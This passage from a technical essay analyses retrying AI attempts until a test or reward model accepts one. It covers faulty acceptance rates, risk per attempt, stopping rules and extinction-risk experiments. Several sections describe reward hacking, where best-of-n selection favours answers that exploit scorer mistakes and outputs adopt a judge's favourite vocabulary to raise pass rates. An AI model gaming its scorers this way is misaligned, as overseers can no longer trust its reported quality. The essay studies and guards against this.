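Yudkowsky adds that if the wish is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the wish comes true. If the chance of a breakdown is $d$ per run, the machine ends up broken with probability $d/(g+b+d)$. For a wish with a one-in-a-trillion chance and a breakdown with a one-in-a-billion chance, the breakdown comes first 99.9% of the time. Ordinary acceptors have the same weakness. Suppose a software test runner wrongly reports a pass once in 10,000 runs because of a glitch, and an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of solving the task. About 99% of the passes will then come from glitches.

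### Why later attempts are more suspect

The faulty share is constant for a single task, but over a mix of tasks it rises with the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this rise in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that a weak model with many attempts could replace a strong one. They had models write short programs for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. HumanEval's own tests served as the acceptor, and a larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the accepted programs were correct.

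An example shows why the share of faulty results rises with more attempts. Half the tasks are easy, with $g$ = 60% and $b$ = 1%, and half are hard, with $g$ = 0.5% and $b$ = 2%. With one attempt per task, 5% of accepted results are faulty. The share is 16% with up to ten attempts and 39% with up to 100. It rises even though the acceptor is no worse than before, because after a few attempts nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and most results accepted on those are faulty. A result accepted on the first attempt has a 5% chance of being faulty, while one accepted on the tenth has a chance of about 80%. Anyone who counts failed attempts can use this, for example by checking late successes more thoroughly.

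It also means that the best number of attempts can be small even when they are free. If a good result earns 1 and a faulty one loses 4, the best limit in this example is three attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that when losses were four times as large as gains, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With large enough losses, the best number was zero. They couldn't explain why the faulty share rose steeply for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and only gradually for others.

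They concluded that retries can't always make up for a weak model. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted results, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate.

Later work has confirmed the ceiling and measured its causes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the share of wrong programs the tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and therefore hard to catch. This and Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models have more faulty programs among those accepted can both be true, because weak models write many more wrong programs. With invented accuracies of 90% for the strong model and 10% for the weak one, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be faulty, compared with about 12% of the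 weak model's. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language models on answers to mathematics problems and to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong mathematics answers by 1.05 and of correct ones by 1.03, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA it multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct ones by 1.07, and accuracy with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 percentage points. Voting reinforces the verdict most judges already give, so it raises the ceiling on accuracy when most of them can detect the error.

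### Keeping the highest score

In best-of-n, the acceptor compares the attempts instead of judging each one separately. It is often a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers. The formula $b/(g+b)$ no longer applies, because the result depends on how many of the very highest scores belong to faulty answers. As $n$ grows, the winning score rises, but the winning answer may get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where selection favours answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

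Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. Suppose correct answers have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Best-of-n picks a correct answer if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few attempts, the averages mostly decide this contest. With many, the spreads do, because the highest of $n$ scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and that distance keeps growing. There are four patterns:

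| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

Reward hacking in the usual sense is the third row. It is the most deceptive pattern, because a trial with a few attempts shows an improvement. To estimate where the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal:

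$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the crossover

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2\right).$$

For example, let correct answers have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, a ratio of 3, so $n^* = e^{3^2/2} = e^{4.5}$, which is about 90. If half of all answers are correct, calculating the accuracy directly gives these results:

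| Attempts | Median score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 90 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 28% |

Accuracy is highest at around ten attempts, far below the crossover of 90, and the whole gain disappears by about 1,000. Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as a rough scale, not the exact best number, although the two were close in their simulations. The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. If $\sigma_w$ were 1.4 instead of 1.5, $n^*$ would be about 1,130, and if it were 1.75, $n^*$ would be only 7. So a bolder policy that produces a wider range of wrong answers can reach the crossover after far fewer attempts.

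Tests of the theory used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, each with 10,000 stored answers, mostly to mathematics and programming problems. Six reward models scored the answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the wider spread of scores, and this combination leads to reward hacking. As the number of answers grew, accuracy with real reward models often levelled off or fell, even though the chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising.

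Since nobody knows in advance which answers are correct, Yano and colleagues also built a stopping rule that uses only the scores. It takes at least 32 samples, fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores, and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops if the other distribution is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated $n^*$. With a reward model that was especially easy to exploit, the rule improved accuracy and needed fewer samples on the datasets where reward hacking occurred. It didn't improve accuracy where more samples were still helping. It can also stop too early when wrong answers have the higher average score, because it then mistakes them for the correct ones.

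A scorer doesn't have to be accurate to be safe for best-of-n. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the error does no harm. A scorer's accuracy also depends on the task. Iyengar found that choosing the answer one combined scorer rated highest gave 86–93% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same scorer reached only about 43%, which was lower than the accuracy of a single judge.

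### What escapes, and why

The acceptor misses some kinds of fault more often than others, so $b$ is a sum over the kinds of fault. Suppose 1% of attempts contain a fault that the acceptor misses one time in 100, and 0.1% contain a fault that it always misses. Then 91% of the accepted faults are of the second kind, so catching every fault of the first kind would remove only the other 9%.

Some faults get through because the acceptor doesn't test for them. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers, and the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list. Accepted faulty programs also tended to be harder to read than correct ones, for example because they didn't follow instructions about naming. The remedy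 for these gaps in testing is a wider test or another acceptor that checks different things.

Other faults cause no harm until after the acceptor decides. One of the ten programs used a loop that was fast enough on the small inputs in the ordinary tests but too slow on large ones. In a real company, such a program might work for a year, until there are enough customers to slow it down. The video game player who saves in a position that can no longer be won has the same problem. A trial period before final acceptance helps, but it makes every retry slower, and some faults take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait.

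The acceptor may also notice the harm but ignore it because it falls on somebody else. A manager who keeps asking a chatbot for staff schedules until one meets the budget may accept a schedule that gives the same two people every night shift. Better tests don't help with this, so the people who would be harmed need a say in what counts as acceptable.

In all these cases the acceptor would reject the fault if it detected the fault and had a reason to reject it. A person with harmful aims wants the harmful result and rejects everything else. For this person, harmful results belong in $g$, not in $b$, and retries make success nearly certain, as they do for the scammer who needs one usable reply. The acceptor then offers no protection, so protection has to come from something this person doesn't control, such as a model that gives harmful results less often, a separate filter or a limit on attempts.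 A company that chooses one level of boldness for all its users therefore can't rely on them to reject dangerous results.

### How to measure the miss rate

Testing which bad outcomes the acceptor lets through requires a separate check that is more thorough than the acceptor and independent of it, such as a larger set of tests, an expert's review or a few months of use. This check is usually too slow or expensive to run on every attempt, but running it on a sample is enough.

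1. Decide what counts as faulty before looking at any results, including faults that appear later or affect other people.
2. Make attempts on a representative set of tasks, with the same model, instructions and level of boldness as in real use. Keep the rejected attempts too.
3. Apply the thorough check to the accepted results. This step alone gives the faulty share.
4. Apply it to a random sample of the rejected attempts. This shows how many faults the acceptor caught and how many good results it threw away.
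5. Calculate $g$, $b$ and the miss rate, separately for easy and hard tasks if possible.
6. Repeat the measurement after any change to the model, its instructions or its boldness.

For example, suppose the acceptor keeps 300 of 1,000 attempts, and the thorough check finds that 285 of these are good and 15 are faulty. Of 100 rejected attempts chosen at random, 15 contain faults that would have done damage, 5 are good, and 80 are obvious failures. That implies about 105 faulty attempts among the 700 rejected, so the miss rate is $15/(15+105) = 12.5\%$. These counts also give $g$ = 28.5% and $b$ = 1.5%, and 5% of the accepted attempts are faulty. With only 15 accepted faults, the 95% confidence interval for that 5% share is about 3% to 8%.

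By the rule of three, confirming that the faulty share of accepted results is as low as the cautious action's 0.04% would take about 7,500 accepted results without a fault. Planting known faults among the attempts measures the miss rate with less work, but planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones.

The fifth step matters because acceptors can be more lenient on some tasks than on others. When Iyengar used one average miss rate for all GPQA questions, the forecast gain from extra judges was at least twice the real gain. Using each question's own rates brought the forecast within 0.2 percentage points of the real gain. Iyengar's planning method uses a pilot of this kind, typically with 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task, to choose how many attempts to make and how much to check them. On new tasks, the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed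 rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

For the sixth step, adjusting the acceptor's threshold is sometimes enough to handle a new model, though tests that only pass or fail have no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only nine did.

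For best-of-n, the aim is to find the $n$ that gives the highest real quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, real quality has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, and proposes finding that peak by comparing scores with real quality once, on a sample of answers. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one answer of known quality per question. Its cautious rule calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement at each $n$, picks the $n$ with the highest limit, and goes back to a single attempt if no limit is above zero.

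The thorough check has to stay outside the retry loop. If someone keeps retrying until a result also passes that check, the check becomes part of the acceptor, and any remaining faults are ones it can't detect.

### Signs of a failing acceptor

- The score rises with the number of attempts while independent checks show no improvement or a decline. Schweisthal and colleagues found this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three different models. The average score of the chosen answer kept going up, but accuracy peaked and then fell.
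- A change makes many more results pass, but nothing else gets better. Wahi reports a new set of instructions that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations had adopted the judge's favourite vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at finding defects.
- Results accepted after many failures turn out to be faulty more often than those accepted at once.
- The highest-scoring results resemble each other in some way that has nothing to do with quality, such as length or a stock phrase.
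- Adding judges never changes the verdict. They may all be right, or they may share a blind spot.
- The acceptor passes a solution to a task that should be nearly impossible. A mistake in the test is then more likely than a success, so the test is the first thing to examine.

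## Choosing the risk level when benefit counts once and harm counts every time

Someone who retries until the acceptor keeps a result ends up with either one reward or one accepted fault, but every attempt uses resources and risks persistent harm. The choice of how much risk to take on each attempt has to account for all of these in one calculation.

### The value of retrying until acceptance

Let $V$ be the value of the whole plan. Every attempt costs $c$ and causes persistent harm worth $qD$ on average. It then ends in one of three ways:

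- With chance $g$ the acceptor keeps a good result, which brings $R$.
- With chance $b$ the acceptor keeps a faulty result, which loses $L$.
- With chance $1-g-b$ the acceptor rejects the attempt, and the plan is worth $V$ again.

Adding these up gives

$$V = -c - qD + gR - bL + (1-g-b)V.$$

Moving the last term to the left leaves $(g+b)V = gR - bL - c - qD$, so

$$V = \frac{gR - bL - c - qD}{g+b}.$$

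It helps to split this into two parts:

$$V = \frac{gR - bL}{g+b} - \frac{c+qD}{g+b}.$$

The first part is the average value of an accepted result, which doesn't depend on how many attempts it took. The second is the average number of attempts, $1/(g+b)$, times the cost of each, $c + qD$. Persistent harm appears only in that sum, so it has the same effect as raising $c$ by $qD$.

Suppose each retry subtracts 0.01 from the total reward, a cautious action has a 90% chance of earning 5, and a bold action has a 2% chance of earning 10.

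| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 4.99 |
| Bold | 9.5 |
| Bold, with a persistent harm of 1,000 at 1 in 10,000 per attempt | 4.5 |
| Bold, with an accepted fault of 100 at 1 in 1,000 per attempt | 4.3 |
| Bold, with both | −0.5 |

The persistent harm averages only 0.1 per attempt, but the bold action needs 50 attempts, so the harm adds up to 5. If the cautious action carried the same harm per attempt, its value would fall only to 4.88, because it rarely needs a second attempt.

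With the accepted fault, 4.8% of accepted results are faulty. These faults subtract 4.8 from the value on average and also make the reward of 10 slightly less frequent.

Cheaper computing doesn't reduce the harm that adds up with each attempt. Even if attempts were free, the bold action would be worth $10 - 0.1/0.02 = 5$, no more than the cautious action. In the earlier comparison of four actions, the long shot, with a 0.5% chance of a benefit of 20, became the best choice when retries cost 0.01. With an expected harm of 0.1 per attempt, it would be worth −2 at that cost and 0 if retries were free.

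The bold action beats the cautious one only if $q$ is below about 1 in 11,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 33,000 tests without harm to show this with 95% confidence. The choice between the two actions can therefore depend mostly on how well someone has measured $q$.

The formula assumes that the chances stay the same across attempts, that separate harms add up, and that no harm stops the retries. It also requires a value for $D$ in the same units as $R$. Someone who refuses to assign a value to a harm can instead limit the chance of that harm per *decision*, which is about $q/(g+b)$ when $q$ is small. For the bold action in the example, this chance is 0.5%, which is 50 times the chance of harm per attempt.

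### A limit on attempts and something to fall back on

Now suppose the player makes at most $n$ attempts and takes a fallback payoff $s$ if the acceptor rejects them all. Write $r = 1-g-b$ for the chance of a rejection. The value with $n$ attempts left is

$$V_n = gR - bL - c - qD + rV_{n-1}, \qquad V_0 = s.$$

The unlimited value $V$ satisfies the same equation, with $V$ on both sides. Subtracting one from the other gives $V_n - V = r(V_{n-1} - V)$, so every extra attempt shrinks the difference by a factor of $r$. After $n$ steps,

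$$V_n = V(1-r^n) + s\,r^n.$$

This is a weighted average of the unlimited value and the fallback. In the table, the fallback is either nothing or the cautious action, worth 4.99.

| Limit on attempts | Bold without harm, then nothing | Bold without harm, then cautious | Bold with persistent harm, then cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.08 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 5.81 | 4.90 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 8.90 | 4.56 |
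| No limit | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

When $V$ is above $s$, every additional attempt helps. When it is below $s$, every attempt hurts, including the first. Written out, an attempt is worth making if

$$g(R-s) > c + qD + b(L+s).$$

The left side is the expected improvement on the fallback. The right side is the sum of the retry cost, the expected persistent harm, and the expected damage from accepting a fault, which includes losing the fallback. Since $n$ doesn't appear on either side, limiting the number of attempts can reduce the damage from a bad action but can't make it a good one. A finite limit above one is best only if something changes between attempts, for example if repeated failures suggest that the task is one of the hard ones.

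### Why the best boldness can rise and then fall

In best-of-n the number of attempts is fixed in advance, and the player chooses how widely they spread. Take the earlier model, in which an attempt's quality has standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $-\sigma^2/2$, and suppose any attempt that falls below −8 also causes a persistent loss of 100. The player then wants the largest value of

$$\beta_n\sigma - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} - 100\,n\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{2} - \frac{8}{\sigma}\right).$$

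Here $\beta_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one such draw falls below $x$.

| Attempts | Best spread without the harm | Best spread with the harm | Chance of harm per attempt at that spread | Value, after subtracting expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1 in 470,000 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.58 | 1 in 110,000 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.55 | 1 in 180,000 | 2.63 |
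| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.57 |

The best spread rises until just under 30 attempts and then falls, reaching about 1.28 at 100,000. The benefit of spread depends on $\beta_n$, which roughly doubles between 10 attempts and 1,000, while the expected harm at a given spread becomes 100 times as large. With few attempts, harm is so rare that the growing benefit raises the best spread, but as attempts increase, the faster growth in harm lowers it.

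More attempts still raise the total value in every row, provided the player adjusts the spread. A player who ignored the harm would choose a spread of 2.51 for 100 attempts. At that spread, 2.6% of attempts fall below −8, and the expected loss of 264 far exceeds the gain of 3.14.

A player who doesn't know $n$ can do well here with a fixed spread of 1.5, which loses less than 0.06 compared with the best spread in any of the four rows. But this result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make the harm more than 20 times rarer when the spread falls from 1.55 to 1.40. An AI agent's worst actions may not become rare nearly as fast when someone lowers its temperature, and then the best spread could be much lower.

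### Near-certain harm is not always a reason for caution

If every attempt brings its own benefit, something done a million times doesn't necessarily have to be done very carefully, although tail amplification seems to imply that it does. Suppose a company uses a bold model to answer customers. Each reply is worth 1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harm of 1,000. A careful model's replies are worth 0.9 and never cause harm. In the last column of the table, the company drafts all the replies for a single customer and keeps one. For simplicity, we assume the drafts are all equally useful.

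| Replies | Chance that the bold model causes harm | Every reply used: bold / careful | One reply kept: bold / careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.99 / 0.9 | 0.99 / 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.9 / 9 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 / 90 | 0 / 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 990,000 / 900,000 | −9,999 / 0.9 |

If the company uses every reply, the bold model is 10% better whether there is one customer or a million, even though a million replies are practically certain to cause harm. If the company keeps only one draft, the careful model is better above ten drafts, even though the chance of any harm at that point is still only 0.01%. The better choice therefore depends on how much harm comes with each unit of benefit, and a high chance of harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify caution.

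Benefit counts every time if doubling the number of attempts would double it. Drafting twice as many replies for the same customer doesn't double the benefit the way serving twice as many customers does. Many real systems serve many customers and draft several replies for each. If a million users each retry until they like a reply, the company should apply the formula for $V$ once per user, and the number of users doesn't affect which model it should choose.

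If a harm can happen only once, the bold model can be better even when that harm is almost certain. Suppose the bold model might leak a secret, again with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per reply, and the leak does 20,000 units of harm. For a single reply the expected loss is 0.2, so the careful model is better, with an expected net benefit of 0.9 against 0.8. But the secret can leak only once, so the total loss never exceeds 20,000, while the bold model's extra benefit of 0.1 per reply keeps adding up. Above about 159,000 replies the bold model is better, although by then it has an 80% chance of having leaked the secret.

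This analysis treats harms as amounts of money that add up. Ten small outages may do much more than ten times the harm of one, for instance if customers leave after the third. The total also doesn't show who is harmed, and bold replies may benefit some customers while harming others.

### When one harm ends everything

Some harms prevent all further attempts. For example, an agent may delete the only copy of the files it needs to start again, or a website may ban the account it uses. The total harm then includes the lost value of the later attempts.

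Weitzman treats this as a special case of his search problem, in which an owner moves a gold-mining machine from mine to mine. Mine $i$ contains an amount $G_i$ of gold. After digging it out, the machine breaks down with probability $q_i$, which ends all mining. The owner must choose the order in which to visit the mines.

Compare two mines, A and B. Starting with A yields $G_A + (1-q_A)G_B$ on average, and starting with B yields $G_B + (1-q_B)G_A$. After cancelling the common terms, A should come first if $q_B G_A > q_A G_B$, which is the same as

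$$\frac{G_A}{q_A} > \frac{G_B}{q_B}.$$

So the owner should always go next to the mine with the highest ratio of gold to breakdown risk. If mine A holds 10 units of gold with a 1% chance of a breakdown, and mine B holds 100 units with a 20% chance, the ratios are 1,000 and 500, so the owner should start with A. That order yields 109 units on average, while starting with B yields 108.

The ratio $G/q$ is also the value of an endless supply of identical mines. Someone who can dig only once should choose B, but someone who must pick one type of mine to dig at forever should choose A. So when one harm ends everything, a longer future is a reason to be more careful now.

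In a footnote, Weitzman mentions an accident that ends the search and also cancels the reward. If each attempt has a chance $a$ of such an accident, and otherwise succeeds with chance $p$, his equation for the reservation price gives

$$z = \frac{(1-a)pR - c}{(1-a)p + a}.$$

For the bold action above, with $p = 0.02$ and $R = 10$, an accident chance of 1% per attempt lowers the value from 9.5 to 6.3, which is still more than the cautious action's 4.99. The bold action becomes worse than the cautious one only when the accident chance exceeds about 1.8%. This limit is much higher than the earlier 1 in 11,000 because an accident here forfeits only a prize of at most 10, rather than causing an outside harm of 1,000.

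### The Extinction Gambling Task

An experiment with real money shows how the right level of risk depends on what people lose when their chance to earn ends. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, gave people 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of causing "extinction". Participants knew all the probabilities and the number of rounds. Extinction stopped them from earning any more in the Keep condition, and in the Lose condition it also wiped out everything they had earned. After attention checks, 90 people remained in Keep and 67 in Lose.

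In the Keep condition, the best strategy is to play safe for the first 56 rounds and take the risk in the other 44. As in the gold mine, safe rounds should come first because they have no chance of a breakdown, and risk becomes attractive when few rounds are left to lose. The strategy earns about £1.13 on average, compared with 50p for always playing safe and 94p for always taking the risk. This is another case where the risk is worth taking despite near-certain disaster, since anyone who follows the strategy has a 90% chance of going extinct before the end.

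The best strategy in the Lose condition is nearly the reverse. Players should take risks early, when they have little to lose, and then become more careful. By a rough calculation, a risky choice adds 4.25p to average earnings but has a 5% chance of destroying everything, so it is worthwhile only while past earnings and expected future earnings add up to less than 85p. Expected earnings from safe play are 50p at the start, and about four wins of 10p bring the total above 85p. A player who gambles until the fourth win and then plays safe has a 67% chance of surviving and earns about 58p on average, compared with 3p for a player who always gambles.

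Participants chose the risky lottery more often in Keep than in Lose, and in both, their risk-taking moved in the right direction over time. At round 50, an estimated 47% of choices were risky in Keep and 10% in Lose.

| | Survivors under the best strategy | Participants who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10% | 23% |
| Lose | 67% | 57% |

The participants were too cautious in Keep. In Lose, their difference from the best strategy was small enough to be due to chance. This surprised Maier and colleagues because finding that strategy requires a computer.

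People did worse in later versions. *Decision making under extinction risk* reports three experiments in which participants mostly chose sensible kinds of strategy but chased losses and gave too little weight to the earnings that extinction would prevent. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants could pay a fixed amount to halve a round's extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%. With the same earnings at stake, halving a 10% risk is worth four times as much as halving a 2.5% risk, but participants paid too much to reduce small risks and too little to reduce larger ones. They went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. These games involved small sums and known odds. People who decide how much risk an AI agent takes also have to guess the odds, so they have even more reason to calculate instead of going by feel.

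Ruin can also come from many small losses, and then the spread of outcomes matters even if every bet is favourable. Whelan (2025), in *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, considers an investor who stakes 1% of the starting capital on each bet in a series, with an expected return of 1% per bet, and stops when the capital has tripled or is gone. If a win pays as much as a loss costs, the chance of ruin is 13%. If a win pays twice the stake but comes less often, the chance is 34%, and if a win pays 20 times the stake, it is 64%. With an expected return of −1%, the effect is reversed, and the boldest bets reduce the chance of ruin from 98% to 71%. A team that pays for retries with the proceeds of earlier successes is in a similar position. Long shots may have the best average return but use up the budget before one succeeds. If the bets are favourable, the team can reduce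 its chance of ruin by making each attempt cheaper.

### What to change when the bold action is too dangerous

The bold action with both kinds of harm was worth −0.5, and switching to the cautious action raises that to 4.99. The formula also gives the value of other options. One is more thorough checking, which in this comparison subtracts an extra 0.009 per attempt and makes accepted faults ten times rarer. Another is to hold back the dangerous step until after acceptance, so that it happens once instead of on every attempt.

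| Change | Value |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5 |
| Check more thoroughly | 3.5 |
| Stop after ten attempts, then take the cautious action | 3.9 |
| Hold back the dangerous step | 4.2 |
| Take the cautious action from the start | 5.0 |
| Hold back the dangerous step and check more thoroughly | 8.4 |

Together, better checking and holding back the dangerous step make the bold action worth choosing, but neither is enough alone, so anyone who tests improvements one at a time might reject both.

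**Be bold in reversible steps and careful at the irreversible one.** If the persistent harm can happen only once per decision, the formula becomes

$$V = \frac{gR - bL - c}{g+b} - qD.$$

The harm is no longer multiplied by the number of attempts. Without accepted faults, this raises the value of the bold action from 4.5 to 9.4. Even if a review at the last step lowered that value by 1, it would still be 8.4, well above the original 4.5.

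This option is often available because most of what agents do is reversible, as Anthropic's sample of tool calls showed. In that sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Stepping in when something looks wrong suits reversible work, but it is too late once a payment has gone through, so the few irreversible steps still need approval in advance.

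**Improving the acceptor** is the right choice when accepted faults cause most of the loss. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific discovery with AI, assumes that the false-positive rate falls as a power of the effort spent checking each candidate. In that model, more checking is worthwhile when there are many invalid candidates, when the checker passes many of them, or when new valid candidates are rare. Bold attempts tend to meet all these conditions. But checking can also be excessive. In the example above, suppose that the original check reduces the payoff by 0.001 per attempt and that doubling the effort always halves $b$. With no persistent harm, ten times the checking raises the value of the bold action from 4.3 to 8.5, while twenty times the checking raises it only to 8.3.

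When attempts are harmless, much depends on the acceptor, as a study of simulated robots shows. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements for a robot arm. A simulator predicted the result of each, scored it for safety and progress, and passed the best one to the arm. The rejected candidates existed only in the simulator, so they could do no harm.

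Going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 4.5% when the simulator was accurate, but only to 9.1% when errors were added to its predictions. In some groups of tasks, more candidates led to more violations. For one set of tasks near simulated human hands, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised the violation rate from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out that group because the effect was strong, and each rate comes from 50 runs.

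They also tried a rule that first discarded every candidate the simulator predicted to be unsafe. Over the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The larger sets contained more high-scoring movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe, and no filter based on the same predictions can remove these.

Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better ones more likely, helped somewhat. With 75 candidates, it lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands. It helped less when the predicted positions of objects were noisy, and no single degree of randomness was best in every case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts points from language model answers that look unlike typical ones, because the scorer is less reliable on them. Quality then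 kept improving as the number of attempts grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. The drawback is that the penalty may also count against a brilliant answer, and the chance of finding one was the reason to take more risk.

One option is to cap the number of attempts or stop sooner. A cap can be set without knowing what went wrong, so it is useful when $q$ and $b$ are poorly known or when failures are a sign that the task is hard, as they were in the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues. But a cap applies to easy and hard tasks alike, and it prevents some attempts that would have succeeded.

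A stopping rule can avoid some of this waste. When harm persists, the searcher should accept a lower result and stop sooner, using Weitzman's reservation price with $c$ replaced by $c + qD$. If the quality of an attempt follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so that higher values are rarer, the reservation price without harm is $\mu\ln(\mu/c)$. With $\mu = 1$ and a cost of 0.01, the searcher should hold out for a result above 4.6, which takes 100 attempts on average. If each attempt also carries an expected harm $qD$ of 0.09, the threshold falls to 2.3 and the search takes ten attempts on average.

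Real searchers don't know the distribution in advance. The method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates the threshold from the scores seen so far, starting with an optimistic value to avoid stopping too early. It matched the scores of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 80% fewer samples at the same quality with a related rule. When the acceptor can only accept or reject, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance saved 5–25% of the budget on programming problems without lowering the success rate. The researchers designed all three methods to save computing, but if $q$ is the same for every attempt, 30% fewer attempts also mean 30% less expected persistent harm.

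**Lowering the spread** is the remaining option when nobody can hold back the harm or detect it in time, as with an agent that has to send real offers to learn how a supplier responds. If the reward stays the same and accepted faults are negligible, a more cautious setting is better when it reduces $c + qD$ by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of success, $g$. With $c = 0.01$ and $qD = 0.1$, a setting that halves $g$ has to bring $c + qD$ from 0.11 to below 0.055. Since $c$ doesn't change, $q$ has to fall by more than 55%.

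Limits on time or on the number of attempts also lower the best level of risk for each attempt. Weitzman notes that a binding time horizon moves the best search towards less risky options, because a searcher who may not get another try can't ignore the bad outcomes. Someone who caps either one for safety should therefore also reconsider how risky each attempt should be. A spread chosen for 100 attempts will be too wide for five, unless persistent harm was already keeping it narrow.

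## Choosing when the agent cannot tell which attempt it is making

All these calculations assume that whoever sets the risk knows how many attempts there will be. The agent making an attempt may not know this, or even whether it has faced the same choice before. A language model's reply depends on its weights, the text it receives and the random draw that picks each word. If a program restores an agent to a checkpoint and removes the failed attempt from the conversation, the model receives the same text on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Fifty copies that answer one prompt in parallel also receive the same text. Every possible reply then has the same probability each time, so the agent has to use the same policy for every attempt.

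### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists studied this condition, called imperfect recall, long before language models. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning the trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who passes both exits ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and the driver knows that on reaching one they won't remember whether they have already passed the other.

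Even an agent with a good memory can be unable to tell which attempt it is making. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who has a perfect picture of every junction in mind but can't work out that this one is the 17th. In another reading, which they trace to a 1957 paper by Isbell, the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and instructions but can't tell each other what they have done. Copies of an AI model are close to this case.

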